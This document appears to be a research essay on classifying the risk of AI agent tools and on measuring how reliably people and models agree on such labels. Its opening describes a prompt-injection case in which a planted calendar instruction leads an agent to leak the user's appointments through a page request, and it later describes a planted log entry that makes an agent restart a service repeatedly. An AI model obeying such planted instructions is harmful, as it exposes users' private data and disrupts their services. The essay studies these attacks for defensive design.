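Suppose an agent has a `read_calendar` tool and a `fetch_page` tool that retrieves the web page at any address. Neither changes anything, so a developer could correctly mark both as read-only. An outsider then sends the user an invitation with an instruction in its description to look up next week's appointments and open a page on the outsider's website, with the appointments written into the page's address. Language models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted in the text they read. If the agent follows the instruction, the outsider's server receives the appointments as part of an ordinary page request. The agent could not leak the appointments this way with only one of the two tools.

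The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The Model Context Protocol maintainers use this idea to argue that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. They conclude that risk is a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

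Rating every combination of tools by hand isn't practical, since 20 tools already make 190 pairs. Someone could instead record whether each tool reads private data, brings in untrusted content or can send data out. Software could then check whether the tools in a session cover all three.

Even one tool can become harmful when used repeatedly. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to restart a service. A planted log entry makes it do so again and again. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline.

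### Tools that change after someone labels them

A developer can also change a tool after someone has labelled it. Yan's permission software could then keep applying its stored label to a tool that has since gained the ability to delete. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a blog post about software that routes agents' tool calls, describes plans to raise an alert when a tool's hint changes from read-only to destructive. The alert would miss a change to the code if the developer didn't also update the hint.

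Software can change from one version to the next, so a risk label describes only a particular version. Chemicals are easier to label in this respect, because the hazards of a pure substance stay the same even when people's knowledge of them changes.

### What people decide when they set rules in advance

If danger depends so much on context, people may struggle to make permission rules before they know the context. Yan tested this in the main experiment of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In it, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them.

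One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 decided only on the ten actions that a language model had referred to them. A third group of 35 first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they left most of the decisions for later. Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

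One likely reason is that a single category covers very different actions. The deletion category, for example, included both moving an advertisement to the trash and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle two examples from each category. A participant's two answers differed in 66 of the 140 pairs, and 53 of those 66 led to an "ask" rule. Yan wrote most of the example pairs to contrast something the user had requested with something they hadn't, so preferences may conflict less often in ordinary life.

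Mixed categories can't explain every "ask" answer. Both actions that read private information went beyond the user's tasks, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never". People didn't know what the assistant would try to read, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

The table shows how often people approved each unrequested action when the assistant asked them.

| Unrequested action | Approved every action themselves | Model referred some actions | Set standing rules |
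|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People in the same group often disagreed. In the first group, 12 of 34 people let the assistant read private messages, so two of them picked at random would have made the same decision about 53% of the time.

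Approval also varied with the design of the permission system. The last column exaggerates the difference because it leaves out people whose rule was "never", whom the assistant didn't ask. But when everyone is counted and automatic actions are included, 60% of unrequested actions still went through under standing rules, compared with 40% in the first group and 46% in the second. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group was statistically significant. The experiment can't show why people with standing rules approved more.

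Individuals weren't always consistent with themselves either. In 56 cases, someone in the third group had said beforehand that the assistant should never do something, set an "ask" rule for that category, and was then asked to approve it. They approved 24 of the 56.

People in the experiment were deciding what to permit, so the results don't establish that they disagree about how dangerous the actions are. Someone might refuse a lounge pass because they don't want one, or approve a phone call they consider slightly risky because it is useful. Their decisions show that a correct description of a tool often isn't enough to settle what an agent may do with it. Everyone could agree that a tool spends money and still want different rules for an airport ride and a lounge pass. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might have led more people to decide in advance.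 People might also choose differently if their own money and messages were at stake.

### Rating what an agent actually did

A rater who knows what an agent did and in what setting has much less to imagine. *AgentBoundary*, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, gives agents four versions of the same task with the same tools. One is openly harmful, one is harmful but sounds routine, one is plainly harmless, and one is harmless but sounds dangerous.

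In one set, every version involves adding a $50,000 invoice from the same supplier to a budget log. In the version that sounds dangerous, the agent must "inject a fabricated invoice", but only in an isolated test environment. The version that sounds routine is described as audit preparation, but the agent must enter an "adjusted" amount and upload the log to the company's real financial system. A fixed risk label on the tool that edits the log would be the same for both.

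People scored the risk of agents' calls from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (no risk). They also scored helpfulness, or how well the agent had handled the task, from 0 to 3. When more than one person scored the same runs, their risk scores matched 91.5% of the time and their helpfulness scores matched 49.6% of the time.

This doesn't necessarily mean that people judge danger more consistently than helpfulness. Yang and colleagues don't report chance-corrected agreement or the distribution of the human scores, but the risk scores were probably skewed towards safe. Their automatic judge rated more than 90% of runs as safe for 14 of the 17 agents tested. Under the instructions, a refusal with no risky call was also normally safe, so some runs needed little judgement. Helpfulness was harder to score because its meaning changed between versions, so that refusing a harmful task could count as "helpful".

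The disagreements about risk were also large. Counting scores one point apart as matches raises the agreement rate only from 91.5% to 91.7%, so nearly all the disputed scores were at least two points apart. Yang and colleagues treat scores of 2 and 3 as safe and lower scores as unsafe, so when two scores are at least two points apart, one is safe and the other unsafe. In about 8% of comparisons, then, two people's scores would put the same run in different categories.

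How serious that is depends on how many runs the raters failed. The table gives the approximate kappa for a safe-or-unsafe decision, assuming both raters fail the same share of runs.

| Share of runs that each rater fails | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.8 |

Kappa would probably be 0.5 or lower if the runs that people scored resembled those of most agents in the benchmark. It could be higher if the scored runs came mainly from the weakest agents, which failed more than a quarter of the time.

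Yang and colleagues also had four people judge whether the versions in 100 sets were safe, and pairs of raters agreed 99.5% of the time. But the raters could see the versions' names, which included "covert malicious", so this figure is weak evidence of how they would judge an unnamed task.

*AURA-Eval* provides better evidence because it includes a chance-corrected figure. Three people judged whether an agent's next action was safe in each of 84 cases. They agreed on 88.9% of judgements, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.759, which is high enough for tentative conclusions by the usual convention. The sample deliberately included safe and unsafe actions and cases that had divided a panel of language models, so it was probably harder than average. But the raters chose between only two labels, and the rubric defines a safe action as one that avoids the particular risk in the scenario. People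 who know the context can therefore agree fairly well about a tool call. None of these studies measured how much of the variation in danger comes from the tool and how much from its context.

### Labelling the worst a tool can do

Chemical labelling distinguishes hazard from risk, which suggests a good reply to the argument from context. A bottle of acid has the same hazard label in a locked cupboard as on a crowded bench, and a tool's label could likewise record the worst that the tool can do. Whoever installs the tool would then assess the permissions, other tools and backups separately, as exposure.

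This reply answers much of the objection. Raters also seem able to do what it requires, since Yan's three raters recorded the strongest capabilities that each tool's metadata indicated and agreed closely. According to *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to supplement MCP's fixed hints, those hints are meant to work the same way.

General tools are harder to classify. `run_shell` can read passwords, wipe a disk, send files to a stranger or install more software, if the account it runs under allows it. The rubric in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* puts system intrusion and large-scale harm in L5, so a shell's worst case is L5. By the same reasoning, a tool that runs any Python code belongs in L5, and one that controls a whole computer probably does too.

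Raters would agree on those labels, but the labels wouldn't separate a command that lists files from one that erases them. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 shell calls in a day and four of them are dangerous. If L5 tools require approval, a person has to review 196 harmless calls to catch the four. If the company lets L5 tools run without approval, the four dangerous calls run without review too.

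Less powerful tools have the same problem on a smaller scale. SamMorrowDrums describes a tool called `manage_files`, which can read or delete files. Because it can delete, its developer has to mark the whole tool destructive. Users then get confirmation requests even for harmless reads, and models may avoid the tool altogether. A worst-case rule also puts many whole agents in the top class, as with the ARC framework from Liu and colleagues.

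Worst-case labels still distinguish a calculator from a shell, and they work well for tools with one narrow purpose. They are least informative for the general-purpose tools that coding agents rely on.

The worst case also depends on an assumption about permissions. A shell can send files to other people when it runs under an administrator's account, but not when it runs in a container with no network connection. Two raters who assume different permissions could reach different worst cases for the same tool. A worst-case scheme therefore has to specify the setting, for example by telling raters to assume the tool has every permission it can use.

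Tools resemble chemicals in some respects. Both can be more dangerous in combination. For example, mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner releases chlorine gas. The GHS has rules for classifying mixtures from their ingredients, and similar rules could classify a session with several tools. Tool labels could also follow the GHS in giving each hazard its own category. This would help with `send_email`, which can disclose data but doesn't delete anything. It would help much less with `run_shell`, which would have nearly every hazard on the list.

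The comparison with chemical labels is weakest after classification. At a workplace, an employer or a trained hygienist can assess the exposure before work starts, and it usually changes slowly enough for them to keep up. An agent's exposure can change within seconds, when it reads a malicious invitation or finds a new credential. If a company's policy goes straight from a tool's label to "allow", "ask" or "deny", nobody assesses the exposure at all. The company is then using a hazard label as a risk label, which the chemical system was designed to avoid.

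### Capability labels, conditional labels and ratings of each call

A company can account for context by handling it outside the label, writing labels with conditions, or having someone rate every call.

| Approach | Work required | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Capability label | Once for each version of a tool | Alpha of 0.88 for kinds of action (Yan) |
| Conditional label | Several labels or rules, and a check before calls | Not measured in these studies |
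| Rating of each call | Every time the agent acts | Alpha of 0.76 for safe or unsafe (Shang and colleagues) |

The two alphas come from different tasks and samples, so the gap between them isn't a reliable measure of how much less consistent people are when they rate each call.

*SEP-1862* would make a tool's labels depend on its inputs. Before a call, the application would send the server the tool's name and inputs, and the server would return hints for that call. For `manage_files` with the action "read", the server would label the call read-only. This suits a tool with a short list of actions, but for `run_shell` the server would have to work out the effect of any command that a model might write. A dishonest server could also mislabel a call as easily as it could mislabel the whole tool. The proposal became a draft in February 2026, and the Model Context Protocol documentation still lists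 as an open question whether hints should be able to change between calls.

Other conditional labels mark tools that are dangerous in combination. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to colour a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action. The agent then avoids mixing the two colours. Raters answer only two yes-or-no questions per tool, but they have to judge which actions are "critical". A rater who thinks of `fetch_page` as a way to read websites might colour it only red and miss that it can also send data out.

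*RATION* sets limits according to the user's task. It extracts explicit limits from the request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum payment. It also matches the request to similar past tasks and uses their records to decide which tools the agent may call and how much activity is normal. By default, each activity limit is the level that 95% of harmless past runs stayed within. The system blocks calls that break an explicit limit or use an unexpected tool. If a call would exceed an activity limit, the system pauses it and prompts the agent to reconsider. An email to an outside auditor could therefore go through in one task and not in another.

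Du and colleagues' system cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks, and on the other three the share was at most 1.4%. These results measure security and don't show whether people would agree on the limits. The system still needs some fixed labels, because one of its activity limits counts calls to tools that change data or contact third parties, and a language model decides in advance which tools those are.

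Rating each call uses the most information and takes the most effort. People who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, approving a thousand calls would take more than two hours. Standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the total time, including setting the rules, fell only to 129 seconds, and that difference could be due to chance. The savings would probably grow over a longer period, since people set the rules only once.

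Language models can rate calls much faster. In *AURA-Eval*, the majority verdict of five models matched the human label on 66 of the 84 action-safety cases, or 79%. When all five agreed, they matched it 97% of the time, so a company could let models handle unanimous cases and send the rest to a person. It would still need to give the models the relevant context, such as what the agent's credentials let it access.

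A company can combine these approaches. Capability labels are enough for a calculator or a weather lookup, which leaves more time to check individual calls to general tools. The company can also replace `run_shell` with narrower tools, such as one that only lists files and one that only runs a project's tests. The worst case for each is easier to state, but the agent can do less.

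## How to test whether a tool-risk taxonomy is reliable

A direct test is to have several people who had no part in writing the taxonomy label the same tools using the same rules, and then compare their labels. Medical researchers have run many such studies, and since 2011 they have had a checklist for reporting them, called GRRAS.

Drawing many items from only a few sources can weaken a reliability study before anyone calculates a kappa. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, describe a student who asked them for statistical help after the data had been collected. Two raters had each assessed 2,625 tissue stains, but all the stains came from five blood vessels in three patients. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, nobody ever reported the agreement results. A study of 2,000 tools from three MCP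 servers would have the same weakness, because one developer's tools tend to resemble each other.

### Choosing the tools

A random sample represents the catalogue but contains few dangerous tools, while hand-picking can supply plenty of them but can also misrepresent the catalogue in other ways. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of tools on randomly chosen servers had no safety hints, compared with 41.5% in an earlier curated sample. Curated samples include many official example servers, whose developers are more likely to add hints.

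A stratified sample combines the advantages of both. In *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) started with 19,498 biopsies and grouped them by original diagnosis and two patient characteristics. They drew cases at random from each group, but took extra cases of two uncommon diagnoses that pathologists often dispute. They planned to correct for the extra cases later, using each diagnosis's actual frequency.

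For tools, a language model or keyword list could provide rough first labels. Researchers would then sample randomly from the tools labeled dangerous, those labeled ambiguous and those labeled safe. They need to include the safe group because the rough labels will mark some dangerous tools as safe.

Suppose 2% of the tools in a catalogue look dangerous, and researchers sample 100 of those and 100 others. If raters agree on 70 of the dangerous-looking tools and 95 of the others, raw agreement is 82.5%. Weighting each group by its share of the catalogue raises the figure to 94.5% (0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 95%). The weighted figure estimates agreement across the whole catalogue, but the 70% is more useful to a company worried about tools that could delete its databases.

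### Choosing and training the raters

The raters should resemble the people who will use the scheme. If the same two security engineers will label every tool a company installs, the study only needs to test those two. If thousands of developers will label their own tools, the raters have to be a sample of such developers, and the analysis has to account for differences between them. Gerke and colleagues recommend settling who the raters should represent before deciding how many to recruit.

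Training should use tools that don't appear in the test, and raters should get about as much training as real users will. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) describes how nine anaesthetists were trained to score videos of simulated emergencies. They took a two-day course, then kept training until their scores on example videos closely matched an expert panel's. Seven completed the training. This is a good way to produce consistent raters, but a taxonomy tested with raters trained this way could look much more reliable than it would be for developers who only skim the rubric.

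### Fixing what the raters see

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP doesn't enforce a match between a tool's description and its code. Raters who see only metadata may therefore choose different labels from raters who read the code or watch the tool run. Researchers could randomly assign raters to these three conditions, with the same tools in each. If agreement rises when people can read the code, vague descriptions were probably causing some of the disputes.

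When models do the rating, their prompts need the same control. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), models rated how far AI agents could take over tasks from different occupations. A model's average rating rose from 1.33 to 1.64 when the software's default prompt told it that it was a coding agent with tools.

Each tool should appear in several contexts, such as a test copy of a system, a live system with backups and one without. The inputs should vary too, as in *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which assigns risk tiers to calls instead of tools.

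### Repeats, reasons and disputes

Some raters should label some of the same tools again weeks later, in a different order. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, their disagreements probably don't come from settled differences of opinion. When the rater is a model, each repeat rating needs to be a new answer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of his repeat requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, which would have made the models look perfectly consistent.

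Raters should write down a reason for each label. On the form that Oster and colleagues designed, they also record whether a case is borderline, how difficult it is and how confident they feel. Reasons matter most when raters disagree about principles. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and they disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. On one factor alpha was −0.20, because the experts had opposing views about what an AI system should do. A clearer rubric wouldn't settle such a dispute unless its writers chose a side.

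Researchers should calculate agreement before the raters discuss any cases. In Oster and colleagues' study, three experts diagnosed each case alone, then met at a shared microscope to settle the cases they disagreed on. In a tool-risk study, the labels settled through discussion can serve as a reference for measuring accuracy, preferably after someone has also read the tools' code and run them.

Several studies have already done parts of this.

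| Part of the design | Who has done it |
|---|---|
| Random sample, labelled without seeing existing labels | *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, with one expert and 150 tools |
| Several people labelling every tool independently | Yan, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with three people and 120 tools |
| Raters recruited from outside the project | Stein, with eight people for tools and six for servers |
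| Same tools in several contexts | Yang and colleagues, with four versions of each task |
| Repeated labels | Yan, but only for a model |

None of these researchers report asking people to label the same tools again later, and none separated the effects of tool, context and rater.

### Dividing the variation among tools, contexts and raters

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, separates the different reasons scores vary. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains it with an invented writing test, in which people write essays on several topics and several raters mark each essay. Scores vary because some people write better, but also because of the topic, the rater, and combinations of these factors, such as a topic that happens to suit one writer.

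The researcher first estimates the variance (how widely scores spread around their average) from each source. They can then predict how reliable an average score would be with more topics or raters by dividing each source of error by the number of topics or raters in the average. In Brennan's example, people's relative scores depend much more on the topic than on the rater, so adding topics improves the test more than adding raters.

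In a study of tools, the tool takes the place of the writer and the context takes the place of the topic. Suppose people rate danger on a numerical scale and the variances are 0.50 for tools, 0.60 for contexts within tools, and 0.40 for raters and residual error together. If a different person makes each rating, then

share due to the tool = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.60 / contexts + 0.40 / ratings).

With three raters and one context, this is 0.50 / 1.23, or about 41%.

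| Contexts per tool | Raters per context | Ratings per tool | Share due to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 41% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 44% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 45% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 83% |

With a single context, even an unlimited number of raters can't raise the share above 0.50 / 1.10, or about 45%, because they remove the 0.40 that comes from raters and residual error but not the 0.60 from context. The same three ratings give a much higher share if they cover three contexts.

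Testing more contexts gives a better estimate of a tool's average danger, but a company has to decide about particular calls. Even exact averages would account for only 45% of the real variation in danger between contexts, and adding raters wouldn't change that because the label ignores context. If the company labels each combination of tool and context instead, the label also captures the 0.60 of variance that comes from context, and three raters are enough to bring the reliable share to 1.10 / 1.23, or 89%.

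These variances are invented, and nobody has published real ones for agent tools. In practice, though, context can affect scores much more than the choice of rater does. In a study by Sinz and colleagues, 18 anaesthetists each managed two simulated emergencies while two raters scored them. For teamwork and decision-making, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.69, but an anaesthetist's scores in the two emergencies correlated at only 0.21. They estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.70 would take more than 20 emergencies per person, and that adding raters would barely help.

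Raters can also be the main limit on reliability. Anand had nine language models score the output of AI systems on a well-known set of test questions, and found that with a single model as judge, reliability couldn't exceed 0.60 however many questions he added. When the models compared two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit rose to 0.99, although they favoured whichever answer came first. Asking people which of two tools is more dangerous might also reduce disagreement, but it would only rank the tools, and someone would still have to decide how dangerous a tool must be to need approval.

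The method treats the step from L1 to L2 as equal to the step from L4 to L5. It also works with averages, so it doesn't suit a label that records the worst a tool can do. Researchers can use related statistical models for ordered classes, but the results are harder to interpret. If some raters are language models, the wording of the prompt can be another source of variation, as in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026).

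### How many tools and raters

A small study can produce an estimate of agreement that is too imprecise to be of much use. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) analyses an example in which five obstetricians each classified 20 recordings of babies' heart rates. Kappa was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67. One obstetrician called far more recordings abnormal than the others did, and without that person kappa was 0.75.

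Researchers can avoid this by choosing the width of the interval first. For two raters, *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* gives an approximate formula for half the width:

half-width = 1.96 × √[observed × (1 − observed) / (n × (1 − expected)²)],

where n is the number of items, and "observed" and "expected" are the two kinds of agreement used to calculate kappa. Suppose researchers expect a kappa of 0.70 and want to know it to within 0.10 either way. If half the tools are high risk, expected agreement is 0.50 and observed agreement is 0.85, so they need 196 tools. If only 5% are high risk, they need about 1,180, which is another reason to sample extra dangerous tools.

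Halving the interval takes four times as many tools, so it matters whether a published "width" means the whole interval or the distance on each side of the estimate. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives 784 items for a kappa of 0.70 and a "width" of 0.05, but by this formula 784 items give an interval of 0.05 on each side, or 0.10 in total. There is usually no simple formula for ordered levels, and *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* uses simulated data instead.

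A study with more raters needs fewer items, but usually more ratings in total. Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that to estimate an agreement rate of 80% to within five percentage points either way, three raters would each have to rate 144 patients (432 ratings), while eight would each have to rate 95 (760 ratings). The larger group may still be worth the extra work if the results have to apply to raters in general.

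A reasonable plan might be to rate 200 tools in three contexts each, with three ratings per context. That makes 1,800 ratings, or 150 for each of 12 people. At two minutes per rating, each person would need about five hours. Ratings of the same tool are related, so the 600 combinations of tool and context don't count as 600 independent items.

A reliability test should measure separately how often raters miss dangerous tools. Even if raters correctly identify all 50 dangerous tools in a sample, their true miss rate could be about 6%.

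### When one mistake is worse than the other

Labelling a dangerous tool safe is usually a worse mistake than the reverse. Researchers need reference labels to count the two kinds of mistake separately, because kappa doesn't show which rater is right.

Yan's simulated bans show how a company could weigh missed dangerous tools against wrongly stopped harmless ones. Sending uncertain tools to the user lowered the share of dangerous tools missed by three percentage points and raised the share of harmless tools wrongly stopped by three. Suppose a company has 2,000 tools, of which 100 can delete data. At those rates, the change would catch three more dangerous tools and interrupt the use of 57 more harmless ones, or 19 for each dangerous tool caught. It is worthwhile if missing a dangerous tool is more than 19 times as bad as wrongly stopping a harmless one. If half the tools could delete data,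 the change would interrupt one harmless tool for each dangerous tool caught.

The relative harm of misses and false alarms also determines how cautiously people should label tools. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should require approval for any tool with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous (1 / (1 + 19)). People will disagree about how bad each error is, so researchers should report both error rates and let readers apply their own weights. The harm from a wrong label depends on how often agents call the tool, since the label affects every call.

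### Estimating the true labels without an answer key

Checking every tool's code takes a lot of work. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the true labels and each rater's error rates together, using only the ratings. According to *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), their model estimates how common each class is and how often each rater gives each label to items that truly belong in each class.

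A computer usually estimates the tools' correct labels and the raters' error rates in repeated steps. It starts with the majority label for each tool and uses those labels to estimate each rater's error rates. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 20% of tools are dangerous. Rater A recognises 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of safe tools, while B and C each recognise 60% and wrongly flag 10%. If A calls a tool dangerous and the others call it safe, the odds that it is dangerous are

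(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.4 / 0.9) = 0.94,

which is a probability of 48%. The majority label is "safe", but a company with the costs above should require approval.

This calculation multiplies the raters' evidence together, which is valid only if their errors are independent once the true label is known. Three independent raters who are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong on one tool in 1,000, but three copies of one model with the same error rate will all be wrong on one in ten, and the method will treat their shared mistake as almost certainly correct. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models' errors are likely to be dependent because the models share training data and methods. Without independence, the ratings can only narrow the true error rates to a range.

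Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard formula converts the correlation between errors into an equivalent number of independent raters:

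effective raters = raters / (1 + (raters − 1) × average correlation).

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli also tried the Dawid and Skene method and other ways of combining the votes, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the models' accuracy and that of nine independent judges.

Better models don't necessarily prevent shared mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each of which was right 91% to 93% of the time. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. For a tool-risk taxonomy, these could be 100 tools whose code someone has read and whose behaviour someone has tested.

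People can share mistakes too. The method also assumes that every tool has one true label. In the dispute over `read_calendar`, if two raters chose L1 and a third chose L3, the method would tend to count the third rater's view as an error.

### What to publish

GRRAS has 15 items, covering matters such as how researchers chose the sample size and whether raters worked independently. Oster and colleagues suggest adding a description of the database the cases came from and of how the researchers established the correct answers. A report on a tool taxonomy should include:

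- the rubric, the training material and any prompts given to models, with the exact model versions
- the version and metadata of each tool, how the researchers sampled it, and the contexts they described
- every rater's original labels and reasons, kept separate from the labels agreed after discussion
- the number of ratings in each class, and agreement for each class with confidence intervals
- the results of repeated ratings, and the variance due to tools, contexts and raters
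- both kinds of error against the reference labels, and how the researchers established those labels.

Yan released much of this, including the codebook, the tools' metadata and the annotation records.

Rating counts can prevent serious misreadings of alpha. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates how mature AI agent projects are, reports an alpha of 0.00 for whether a project's instructions are explicit and have an owner, even though 75 of the 76 ratings were identical. For whether a project documents its purpose, alpha is 0.69, with an interval from −0.02 to 1.00.

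Researchers should also choose their agreement coefficient and weights before they see the ratings. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing deployed AI systems, and their instructions specified quadratic weights in advance. The paper also reports unweighted kappa, kappa with linear weights, and the raw agreement, which was five exact matches out of seven.
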